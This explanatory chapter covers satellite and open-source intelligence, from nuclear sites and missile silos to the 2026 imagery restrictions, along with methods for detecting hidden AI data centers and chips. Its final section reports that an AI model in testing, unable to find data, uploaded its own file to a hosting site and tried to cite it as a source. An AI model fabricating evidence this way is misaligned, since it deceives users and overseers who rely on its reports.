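Bruce helped found the profession he advocates for, so his account may be biased in its favor. In 2020 he called for another strong interagency committee and suggested three ways to organize the analysts: in separate units, in small cells that advise other offices, or as individual specialists within regional teams. He considered the last option the least disruptive, but perhaps the weakest unless managers were committed to it.

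## Commercial satellites, open sources and the surprises that still happen, 2000–2026

When the CIA was searching for Iraqi weapons in 2002, it no longer had a near-monopoly on detailed satellite photographs. Ikonos, launched in 1999, was the first commercial satellite whose pictures showed objects about a meter across. Private researchers could buy the kind of images that Corona had once supplied to a few officials in Washington, so governments had to hide from many more observers.

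### What outsiders can now see

By 2014 the best commercial pictures showed details about 30 centimeters across. Planet Labs, a Californian company, later began photographing nearly all of the Earth's land every day at about three meters per pixel. At that resolution a 60-meter building is about 20 pixels long but a 12-meter truck is only about four, so analysts use the daily pictures to find places that have changed, then order sharper ones to identify what is there.

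Frequent pictures also reduce the problem of clouds. If clouds hide a site on 70% of days, a satellite that passes once a week has a 30% chance of a clear view that week, while one that passes daily has a 92% chance of at least one.

The European Union's Copernicus program provides both optical and radar satellite images for free. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) explains that the Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images with details down to ten meters, while Sentinel-1 uses radar. Radar works at night and through clouds, and thermal sensors can detect fires and hot machinery.

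Most large ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, and hobbyists collect the signals. Crews can switch the signals off or falsify them, but Geoawesome reports that researchers have used Sentinel-1 to study shipping near the Strait of Hormuz without relying on these signals.

Phones and social media add evidence that nobody meant to publish. Early on February 24, 2022, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, and his colleagues used Google Maps to spot a traffic jam on a Russian road leading to the Ukrainian border. A recent radar image had shown a Russian armored unit nearby. Before President Putin announced the invasion, they concluded that it was starting. The traffic data probably came from the phones of civilians whom the army was holding up.

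### Natanz, 2002

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building a plant near the town of Natanz to make nuclear fuel. The group's source is still disputed, and some journalists have reported that Israel supplied the information.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, obtained commercial pictures of the area taken that September. They showed very large underground halls under construction inside a guarded perimeter. In December the institute published the pictures and identified the site as a plant for enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. This identification was more specific than the exiles' claim and turned out to be right.

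The pictures could not show what Iran would put in the halls. The International Atomic Energy Agency had asked Iran about Natanz in September, but its director did not get there until February 2003. Iran then acknowledged a pilot plant and a much larger one designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Inspectors' samples from the pilot plant contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on imported equipment.

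As at Dimona, a human source drew attention to the site. The commercial pictures let outsiders test the exiles' claim within months and made it harder for governments to keep the matter quiet. They were also well timed, because Iran later covered the halls with concrete and earth. Iran said it had broken no rule, because its agreement with the agency required it to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived.

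### China's missile silos, 2021

Researchers found China's new missile silos without a tip from anyone outside the government. Analysts had already seen China build a few silos at a training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, under large inflatable domes that hid the work from satellites. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Lewis, searched Planet's images of China's northern deserts for similar domes and found them near Yumen, in Gansu province.

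He and Lewis counted 119 nearly identical construction sites, about three kilometers apart in a grid. Sharper images showed circular pits at the sites without domes. Trenches, apparently for cables, ran toward what looked like underground control centers. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were a wind farm, but wind farms don't need domes or underground control centers.

The *Washington Post* reported the discovery at the end of June 2021. Within a month, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second silo field near Hami, in Xinjiang, where China appeared to be planning about 110 silos. In August, researchers at a US Air Force institute described a third in Inner Mongolia. US Strategic Command publicly welcomed the second discovery as support for its own warnings. The Pentagon later counted at least 300 silos in the three fields.

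The domes hid the details of each silo but made the field easier to recognize. China had used the same distinctive cover at Jilantai, so Eveleth could treat the camouflage as an indicator.

The number of silos does not establish the number of missiles, however, because China could fill every silo, or leave many empty and still force an attacker to aim at all of them. In late 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100. Equating silos with missiles would be an error like the one behind the missile gap, when Americans inferred launchers from missile tests.

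### Is secrecy eroding?

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022) that governments are losing control over intelligence, and that private nuclear sleuths can now find things that once only a spy agency could. Lewis argues similarly from his own group's discoveries. The silo fields are strong evidence for this view. China spread construction over thousands of square kilometers for more than a year, and a few people with access to commercial images found it.

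Zegart also warns that amateurs can be confidently wrong. In 2011 a Georgetown University project led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's military tunnels and suggested they might hold as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, several times more than most estimates. The tunnels were real, but their length was poor evidence of how many warheads they held.

Governments have adapted to being watched. Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, after their intelligence services had followed it for some time, and private analysts located it on commercial images only afterward. Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them. China's activity around Taiwan is so constant that most of what observers see there is uninformative.

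The known cases also leave out whatever private analysts have missed. The discoveries show that large, distinctive construction in open country is now very hard to hide, but they provide much less evidence about how hard it is to hide a workshop in an industrial district.

### Governments restrict the pictures

A government can also ask satellite companies to withhold images. In March 2025, during a dispute with Ukraine, the United States briefly suspended Ukrainian access to a US government service that distributes commercial satellite images. That year the European Union also appeared to limit public access to Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea. An expert said in Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* that the limits may have been meant to protect ships from the Houthis, whom a Chinese company had allegedly been helping with satellite images.

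Much broader restrictions followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 9, Planet told customers that it would delay new images of Iran, the Persian Gulf, allied bases and existing conflict zones by 14 days. The company feared that adversaries would use the images to choose targets, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). Planet had already imposed a 30-day delay during the Gaza war, SpaceWar notes. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Planet and its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, both said no government had ordered the limits.

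On April 4 Planet went further and withheld images of the whole conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since March 9. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. Vantor told Reuters that nobody had contacted it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, though it was already applying its own controls. Planet would still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

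By early July Planet had reopened its Iranian archive. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* describes about 250,000 images showing damage at nearly 800 military sites. Restrictions remained on Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). By late November Planet had partly restored its images of the Middle East.

The European restrictions were less public. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found a 24-hour delay between when the Sentinel satellites took pictures and when the public could download them. Libnanews reports that the delays began on March 28 and also affected Israel and the eastern Mediterranean, and that other restrictions covered the Red Sea and the Gulfs of Aden and Oman. The European Commission confirmed on November 5 that it was restricting some images but would not say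 where. According to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*, the EU had published a decision in July to delay images of the Gulf of Oman at American request, then declared it void two weeks later.

These limits had a real military purpose, since fresh pictures of a base can help an enemy aim at it. But pictures from the first days of the war had also embarrassed Washington. Journalists used them to show that an American missile had probably hit a school in Minab, where Iran said about 175 people had died. President Trump denied it, but a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, quoted in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, thought the limits affected the American public's understanding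 more than the battlefield.

Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions on Middle East satellite imagery worked even as a military measure. In Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), he says that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, Iran could buy images that journalists and aid workers could not. It is hard for the American companies to refuse the restrictions because the US government is their largest customer. The House Intelligence Committee has also asked for a new plan to regulate companies that work with the government.

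The length of the delay matters greatly for warning. A 14-day delay would hardly have affected the search for silos that took more than a year to build, but it would have made commercial pictures useless against an attack whose visible preparations took ten days. Observers also need to know about a restriction, or they may mistake a lack of new pictures for a lack of activity, as American analysts did when the U-2 was not flying over western Cuba.

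### Surprise under constant observation

On August 6, 2024, Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region across a border that drones and satellites monitored every day. Ukraine did not tell its allies in advance, and it told most of its own soldiers very little. Ukraine could easily explain the troops in the neighboring Sumy region because it was expecting a Russian attack there.

According to captured documents reported by *The Guardian*, Russian officers had been warning since January of a breakthrough at the border. By June they were warning specifically of an attack toward the town of Sudzha, which Ukraine took in August. Yet the border units remained short of men. Secrecy probably hid the date and size of the attack, but it can't explain why Russia did so little about a plan its own officers had described.

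Ukraine hid its preparations much better before it attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones on June 1, 2025. Its security service had smuggled the drones into Russia and loaded them into wooden cabins carried on trucks. The cabin roofs opened by remote control near the bases. President Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. A satellite may well have photographed the trucks, but they looked like ordinary freight, so the pictures would have had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number closer to 20.

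Russia's bombers were parked in the open, where commercial satellites could photograph them, so greater visibility favored the attacker. People who claim that secrecy is eroding tend to assume that the defender is the one watching.

Israel's attack on Iran on June 13, 2025, depended less on hiding forces. Israel's aircraft and its threats to use them were public knowledge. Two days earlier, Washington began withdrawing some staff from the region, which was a public indication of danger. But American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on June 15, and Iranian officials reportedly expected no attack before then. Israel also hid some preparations, including drones its agents had brought into Iran. In a Modern War Institute essay, Shapira thinks that Israeli deception probably worked by reinforcing what Iran already believed, and cautions that abundant data can create an illusion of certainty.

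The United States joined the attack on June 22. Two days after Trump said he would decide within two weeks, several B-2 bombers flew west over the Pacific. Flight trackers followed the aircraft supporting them, and news outlets reported that the bombers were heading toward Guam. Seven other B-2s flew east with little radio contact and bombed Fordow and Natanz. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later confirmed that the western group was a decoy. An air force decides what its aircraft broadcast, so the deceiver partly controlled what flight trackers could see, as with the flypasts over Moscow in 1955.

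Iran expected that Fordow might be a target. Commercial satellite images from the days before the raid showed trucks at the site and earth piled at its tunnel entrances. The decoy therefore concealed the timing and route of the attack, but not the possibility of one.

The American raid on Caracas in January 2026 followed a similar pattern. The United States had been assembling warships in the Caribbean since the previous August, in full view of the press. The ships could support a blockade, a bluff or an attack. On January 3 American forces struck the city and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American officials said they had waited several days for better weather, so even a spy who knew the plan might have reported the wrong date. Iran had even less reason to doubt that an attack was possible when the United States and Israel struck it eight weeks later, since both had bombed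 it the previous June.

Of these operations, only the drone strike on the bombers depended mainly on concealing preparations. In the others, observers could see much of the force but not the decision to use it. Suppose satellites show that an army is ready, there is an even chance that it will attack within 100 days, and nothing indicates which day. The chance of attack on any particular day is about 0.5%. Staying on full alert for all 100 days would be very expensive, and sharper images of the army would not help the defender predict the day.

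Better observation has made it much harder to build a large military capability in secret, as Zegart and Lewis argue. The critics are right that it has done far less to reveal a leader's intentions, but intentions were also hard to detect in 1968, when Soviet leaders made their final decision to invade Czechoslovakia only days before their troops crossed the border.

### A model of hiding and finding nuclear programs

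Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether new technology will help secret nuclear programs more than it helps the people looking for them. They give concealment a score, *P*, and detection a score, *D*, and subtract:

*RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)*

RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index, and *t* is the number of years after 2025. A positive RAI means the hider has the advantage. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, so the index starts at −30.

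Allison and Herzog assume that concealment improves smoothly, because companies develop AI, 3D printing and design software for commercial reasons. It improves quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. They assume that detection improves in steps, because governments and inspectors usually act after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's program in 1991. Detection gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7 in the standard case, and 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 in a crash program.

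The next step turns the index into a chance of detection:

*chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))*

The 0.10 means that a secret program always runs at least a 10% risk of discovery. The crash program also raises the 0.4 to 0.6. The model assumes that states start secret programs at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

The table gives the results for slow, moderate and very fast growth in concealment. The crossing times follow from the model's formulas.

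| Growth in concealment | Detection effort | Years until concealment leads | Chance of at least one undetected program in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in 36 months | Standard | 6.3 | 16% |
| Doubles in 36 months | Crash program | 10.3 | 0.3% |
| Doubles in 25 months | Standard | 4.4 | 23% |
| Doubles in 25 months | Crash program | 7.2 | 12% |
| Doubles in 7 months | Standard | 1.1 | 33% |
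| Doubles in 7 months | Crash program | 1.4 | 32% |

With the standard detectors, the formula's chance of detection drops sharply, from 98% when concealment trails by ten points to 12% when it leads by ten. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when concealment takes the lead. Each year after that adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 expected undetected programs, so the 3.7 such years in the first row give about 0.17 programs, which corresponds to the 16% chance.

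This also explains two of the model's results. Under the fastest growth, the crash program barely reduces the risk because it delays the crossing by only about four months. Under the slowest, it appears to eliminate the risk, but concealment still takes the lead about four months after the ten-year period ends.

In another version, states start more programs once they see they can hide them. The chance of an undetected program under the fastest growth then rises from 33% to 76%, or 59% with the crash program. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case, controlling the technology or reducing states' desire for a bomb would help more than better detectors.

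Allison and Herzog call the index a framework for thinking, not a forecast. That caution is necessary because nobody has measured concealment or detection on these scales, and the model leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. They defend the rate of 0.05 partly by counting discovered programs, which leaves out any that stayed hidden. They also say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

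The model's assumption about detection is also open to question. Planet's daily images came from a commercial company, not from a government responding to a crisis, so detection may improve more steadily than the model allows. Detection can also get worse, although the model's *D* never falls. In 2026, one American request cut off much of the public's satellite view of a region where inspectors and private analysts had been watching a nuclear program for more than 20 years, while governments with their own satellites could still see it.

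## Hidden AI data centers: what can be detected

Training a large AI model, which means running huge amounts of data through it until its performance improves, takes buildings, electricity, cooling, money, skilled staff and thousands of specialized chips. Ordinary companies use all of these openly, and a secret AI program would need nothing as distinctive as uranium, anthrax or a missile range. Analysts looking for undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or data centers that rivals, regulators or inspectors do not know about, therefore face much the same problem as with Biopreparat, whose equipment also had civilian uses.

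Researchers count AI hardware in H100-equivalents to compare different chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

### Counting fans from orbit

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so a large one needs large cooling machines, usually outdoors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. According to its *Methodology*, the three together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI then counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to calculate how much power the computers use and how many chips that power could run. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the group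 concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about power.

Epoch estimated that seven cooling towers with two large fans each gave a Google site in Omaha 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Product specifications suggest that this method could be wrong by a factor of two. At sites where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so its errors may be larger at new sites. It once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

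Air pollution permits help identify data centers in the United States, where operators usually need one for their diesel generators. The applications may include the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints, but they describe plans, which can change. Many other countries do not publish permits online, and a secret site is unlikely to have a public one.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a complex in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. By June 2025 one building looked finished, and colored streaks in the image indicated that some of its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 vapor was visible above that building's towers but not above a newer building with a crane over it, so Epoch counted only the first as fully running. By August Epoch estimated that the whole site had 170 MW of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The images are good evidence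 for the power estimate, but the chip count is less certain because Epoch had to infer which Huawei chips were inside and relied on a reported figure for how many racks were full.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with company announcements and permits. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of a 100 MW data center were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

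xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI removed some after complaints, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. She concludes that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centers whose locations are unknown or tracking what happens in them once they open. She had worked on Epoch's project, so the study is not an independent test of that project's methods. She suggests that thermal images could show more about sites in operation, but she did not test this. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 meters.

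A building without visible cooling equipment may still be a data center. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch thinks one hall can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. In hot countries, operators may put substations indoors to control their temperature, so a lack of visible equipment is not good evidence of concealment.

### Who is using the computers, and for what?

Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They rent chips from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, often under secret terms. Even a complete list of buildings and owners would therefore leave out many users.

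Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. An analyst who had photographed the buildings, measured their power and identified their owners would have learned nothing about this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless it requires something like the identity checks that banks make on their customers.

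An outside observer also cannot see what the chips are computing. Developers use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and a satellite detects warm exhaust in either case. The distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, so intercepting outside communications would reveal little of it.

### How small a data center can be found?

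In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, tried to establish the size below which each detection method stops working. They think satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) if nobody is hiding them.

Cooling makes large data centers easier to detect than small ones. A 10 MW site can fit on about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW one fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

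The 10 MW figure comes from a small project by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to classify satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, and a program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

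Finding a data center in a large country is harder than recognizing one in a picture. Suppose a program checks a million buildings, 500 of which are data centers, and recognizes all 500 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Analysts would have to investigate about 21 flagged buildings for every real data center, and most of the real ones would already be on public lists.

Electricity records also provide a clue, because data centers draw nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a data center could be mistaken for one of them, just as Iraq's calutrons could pass for other heavy industry. A utility would notice a 10 MW customer without knowing it was running AI, and a foreign government would usually need the utility's cooperation to see the records. The records would not show power generated on site. Seismic and sound sensors work only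 near a site that analysts already suspect.

How much computing a given amount of power can support also depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 MW, or about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1 kW. A 10 MW site could therefore hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those in Memphis, but only about 5,000 with Huawei's. This makes a Chinese program that relies on domestic chips easier to see, because it needs more power for the same computing.

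Deliberate concealment would make all of these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They add that researchers have barely studied concealment.

### Data centers under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) is a detailed study of one form of concealment. It examines whether a state could train a leading model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and who would notice.

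The idea of an underwater data center has some basis. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed. But that capsule drew 240 kilowatts, while the hypothetical cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

Teague and colleagues think power and cooling would be manageable in an underwater data center, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by unplugging and cleaning a connector, which is very difficult in a sealed container underwater.

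Once running, the cluster would be hard to detect. Normal variations in sea temperature would usually mask its heat. Listening devices would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to pick it up, and the hum of its transformers would resemble that of wind farms and pumping stations.

The construction and upkeep of an underwater data center would be much more visible than the site itself. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships, and repairs would keep bringing vessels back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but less likely than underground ones or ones disguised as ordinary industry.

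This finding resembles the one about Ajman and Memphis, where construction was also easier to observe than operation. If that holds generally, observers need to watch a site before it is finished, or at least have old images of it. The long gaps in public coverage of the Middle East in 2026 would then matter, because some of the most useful evidence about a data center dates from its excavation.

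### How much computing is enough?

The danger from a hidden site depends on how long it would take to train something important. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that many developers have used, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. For a run of 5×10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest that outsiders had estimated by 2025, the time on 10,000 chips is:

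*5×10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 1.25×10^8 seconds, or about four years*

The table gives the same calculation for other sites and for a run of 10^24 operations, which is the lowest ceiling in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 5×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 40 years |
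| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 7 hours | 5 months |

Epoch believes that most leading developers now train at 8-bit precision, and it rates an H100 at almost 2×10^15 operations a second at that precision. At the same efficiency, 8-bit training would halve all of these times.

Detection is therefore most reliable for the sites that could train the largest models. A developer with 10,000 chips would probably not spend four years on one model. A treaty ceiling of 10^24 operations might be safer than the 10^27 in other proposals, which 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach. But satellites could not be used to enforce the lower ceiling, because a developer could exceed it in a month with 1,000 chips, and the classifier missed every site of about that size.

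Progress in training methods changes the figures throughout the table. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a result that takes 10,000 chips four years today would take them 16 months after one year of progress and about five months after two. More efficient chips would also let the same computing power fit in a smaller building. A detection system that was adequate when an agreement began could therefore become inadequate even if no one built a larger site.

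Developers can also split a training run among several sites, though slow connections between them reduce efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten expect methods that need less communication to make this easier. Each of ten sites with 10,000 chips is harder to see than a single site with 100,000. But each has its own staff, deliveries and neighbors, and discovering one may lead to the others. If each site had an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 89%.

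### Tracing the chips

Chips are easier to count during production than after they disperse. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Nobody today could build a secret factory for leading AI chips. Researchers can therefore use production figures to estimate how much computing power exists and compare that estimate with the amount they have located.

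Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities Epoch had found held 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and that Epoch had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, judging by Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The 15% figure is from November 2025 and is out of date. A year later, Epoch estimated that its database covered 45%, with a likely range of 30% to 78%. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, because Epoch began with the largest American sites and is still adding smaller and foreign ones.

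Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten assign 1.12 million to China. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder to smaller companies, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is very rough because errors in the public data can be as large as the limit itself. In April 2026, Epoch corrected an error that had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice.

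Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One part of the estimate starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted or went missing. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. The other part multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each might sell.

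The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch assumes about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two other estimates are fairly close, but one was built on the other, and Epoch's dealer model also drew on the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Customs data are a more independent source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 analysis that found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched six months of government records and said its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

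Many smuggled chips seem to have gone to companies, in orders of a few hundred or a few thousand, and selling them is legal inside China, so they are not necessarily in a secret government program. But because of smuggling, an inspector could not rely on the manufacturer's sales records to learn how many chips a country had.

### Money and people

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, two-thirds of it for servers and networks. A typical 10 MW site would therefore cost about $380 million, and a 100 MW site about $3.8 billion. A company would struggle to hide the larger sum from its lenders and auditors, though a large state could put it in a military budget. The smaller sum would be barely noticeable because it is less than a thousandth of annual American investment in AI computing, at the early 2026 rate of 1.4% of the economy reported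 in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Financial records can also show who paid for a site when the building gives no indication, but they don't show what the owner runs on it.

People can explain what a building is for, as Pasechnik did for Biopreparat. A large AI program needs researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. It might also be informative if many specialists in training large models left their jobs at about the same time, but a few departures would mean little because specialists in this industry change jobs often. This source is weaker for smaller sites, which have fewer employees and are also harder to identify by satellite.

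### What an agreement could verify

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for verifying international limits on AI and divided the task into three parts. Inspectors would have to make sure that monitored data centers obey the rules, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that no existing chips remain hidden.

Proposals for monitored sites include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices that measure power and network traffic, and repeating parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. As a last resort, inspectors could have the power cut off. Governments could also track each new chip from the factory to its destination. Monitoring sites and tracking chips both still involve unsolved technical problems, but inspectors would at least know which chips to look at.

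Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of the eight proposals. Six rely on satellites, five include whistleblower protection, and two would monitor where researchers work, but none examines how well these measures would work against smaller sites. A system that watched only declared data centers could miss undeclared ones, a weakness it would share with the older nuclear inspections.

Finding hidden data centers would be easier if new chips could no longer escape tracking, because inspectors would then need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began. Chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones, so an old hidden stock would gradually matter less unless training methods improved faster. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They do not address whether governments would let foreigners into their most valuable facilities or what anyone would do about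 a violation.

### Can rivals see each other's AI projects?

Observation matters even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. If a state saw a rival getting close, it would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by striking the rival's data centers. Teague and colleagues point out that such deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power.

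Critics such as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold reply that data centers and chips are only indirect evidence of progress, and that the decisive parts of an AI project are not visible in this way. A rival might find a much better training method, or have a model whose abilities it has not revealed, while its buildings look the same.

The physical evidence supports Hendrycks and his co-authors on scale. Epoch found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A state relying on such a cluster would need much better methods to keep up with rivals that build openly.

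The difficulty of predicting timing supports the critics' case. If all of Colossus 2 were used to train a single model, it could complete 5×10^26 operations in about ten days at the rate used above. A rival can watch such a site for the year or two it takes to build and still have no sign of when the important training run will start or whether it has already finished. Armies on a border have often posed the same difficulty. A government that acted on capability alone would have to threaten every large data center, including those used mostly to answer customers' questions.

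Security measures make detection harder. Developers have good reason to protect their models from theft, and governments to protect important data centers from attack. They may isolate the computers from outside networks, restrict access, or build underground. These precautions also reduce what outsiders can learn, so a rival may not be able to tell whether a site is being protected or hidden. The deterrence proposal could make the problem worse, because a credible threat of sabotage gives each side more reason to harden its sites.

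People can easily suspect a hidden data center without evidence of one. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a huge military complex southwest of Beijing, with deep excavations that experts thought would become bunkers for wartime leaders. Some people have since speculated that it might hide an AI program, but no public evidence supports this. A command post would probably also have deep excavations and tight security, so these are weak evidence of one. A power supply and cooling equipment far beyond what a headquarters needs would be better evidence, because 100,000 H100s produce at least 100 MW of heat, which even an underground site must release.

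## What AI companies conceal, disclose and exaggerate

Satellites can show roughly how much computing power an AI company has, but outsiders rely mostly on the company to learn what it has built with that power. In 2026, several companies turned out to have had accidents that nobody outside had noticed, and some had known for weeks without saying so publicly.

### What outsiders cannot see

An AI company's best model is often unreleased. Internal deployment, a company's use of an unreleased model in its own work, lets employees write code and run experiments with a system that rivals and regulators have never tested. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document it published with the model. It didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, so for seven months anyone who judged OpenAI by its products was judging an earlier model.

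Companies also keep their training methods secret. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* marks OpenAI's main sources of new human-made training data, and the instructions OpenAI gives those sources, as "not disclosed". Even a complete count of OpenAI's chips would not show how well it uses them.

Accidents during testing can be just as hard for outsiders to see. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could support its answers with public data. When the model could not find the data it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and tried to cite that file as its source. OpenAI disclosed this 11 months later, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

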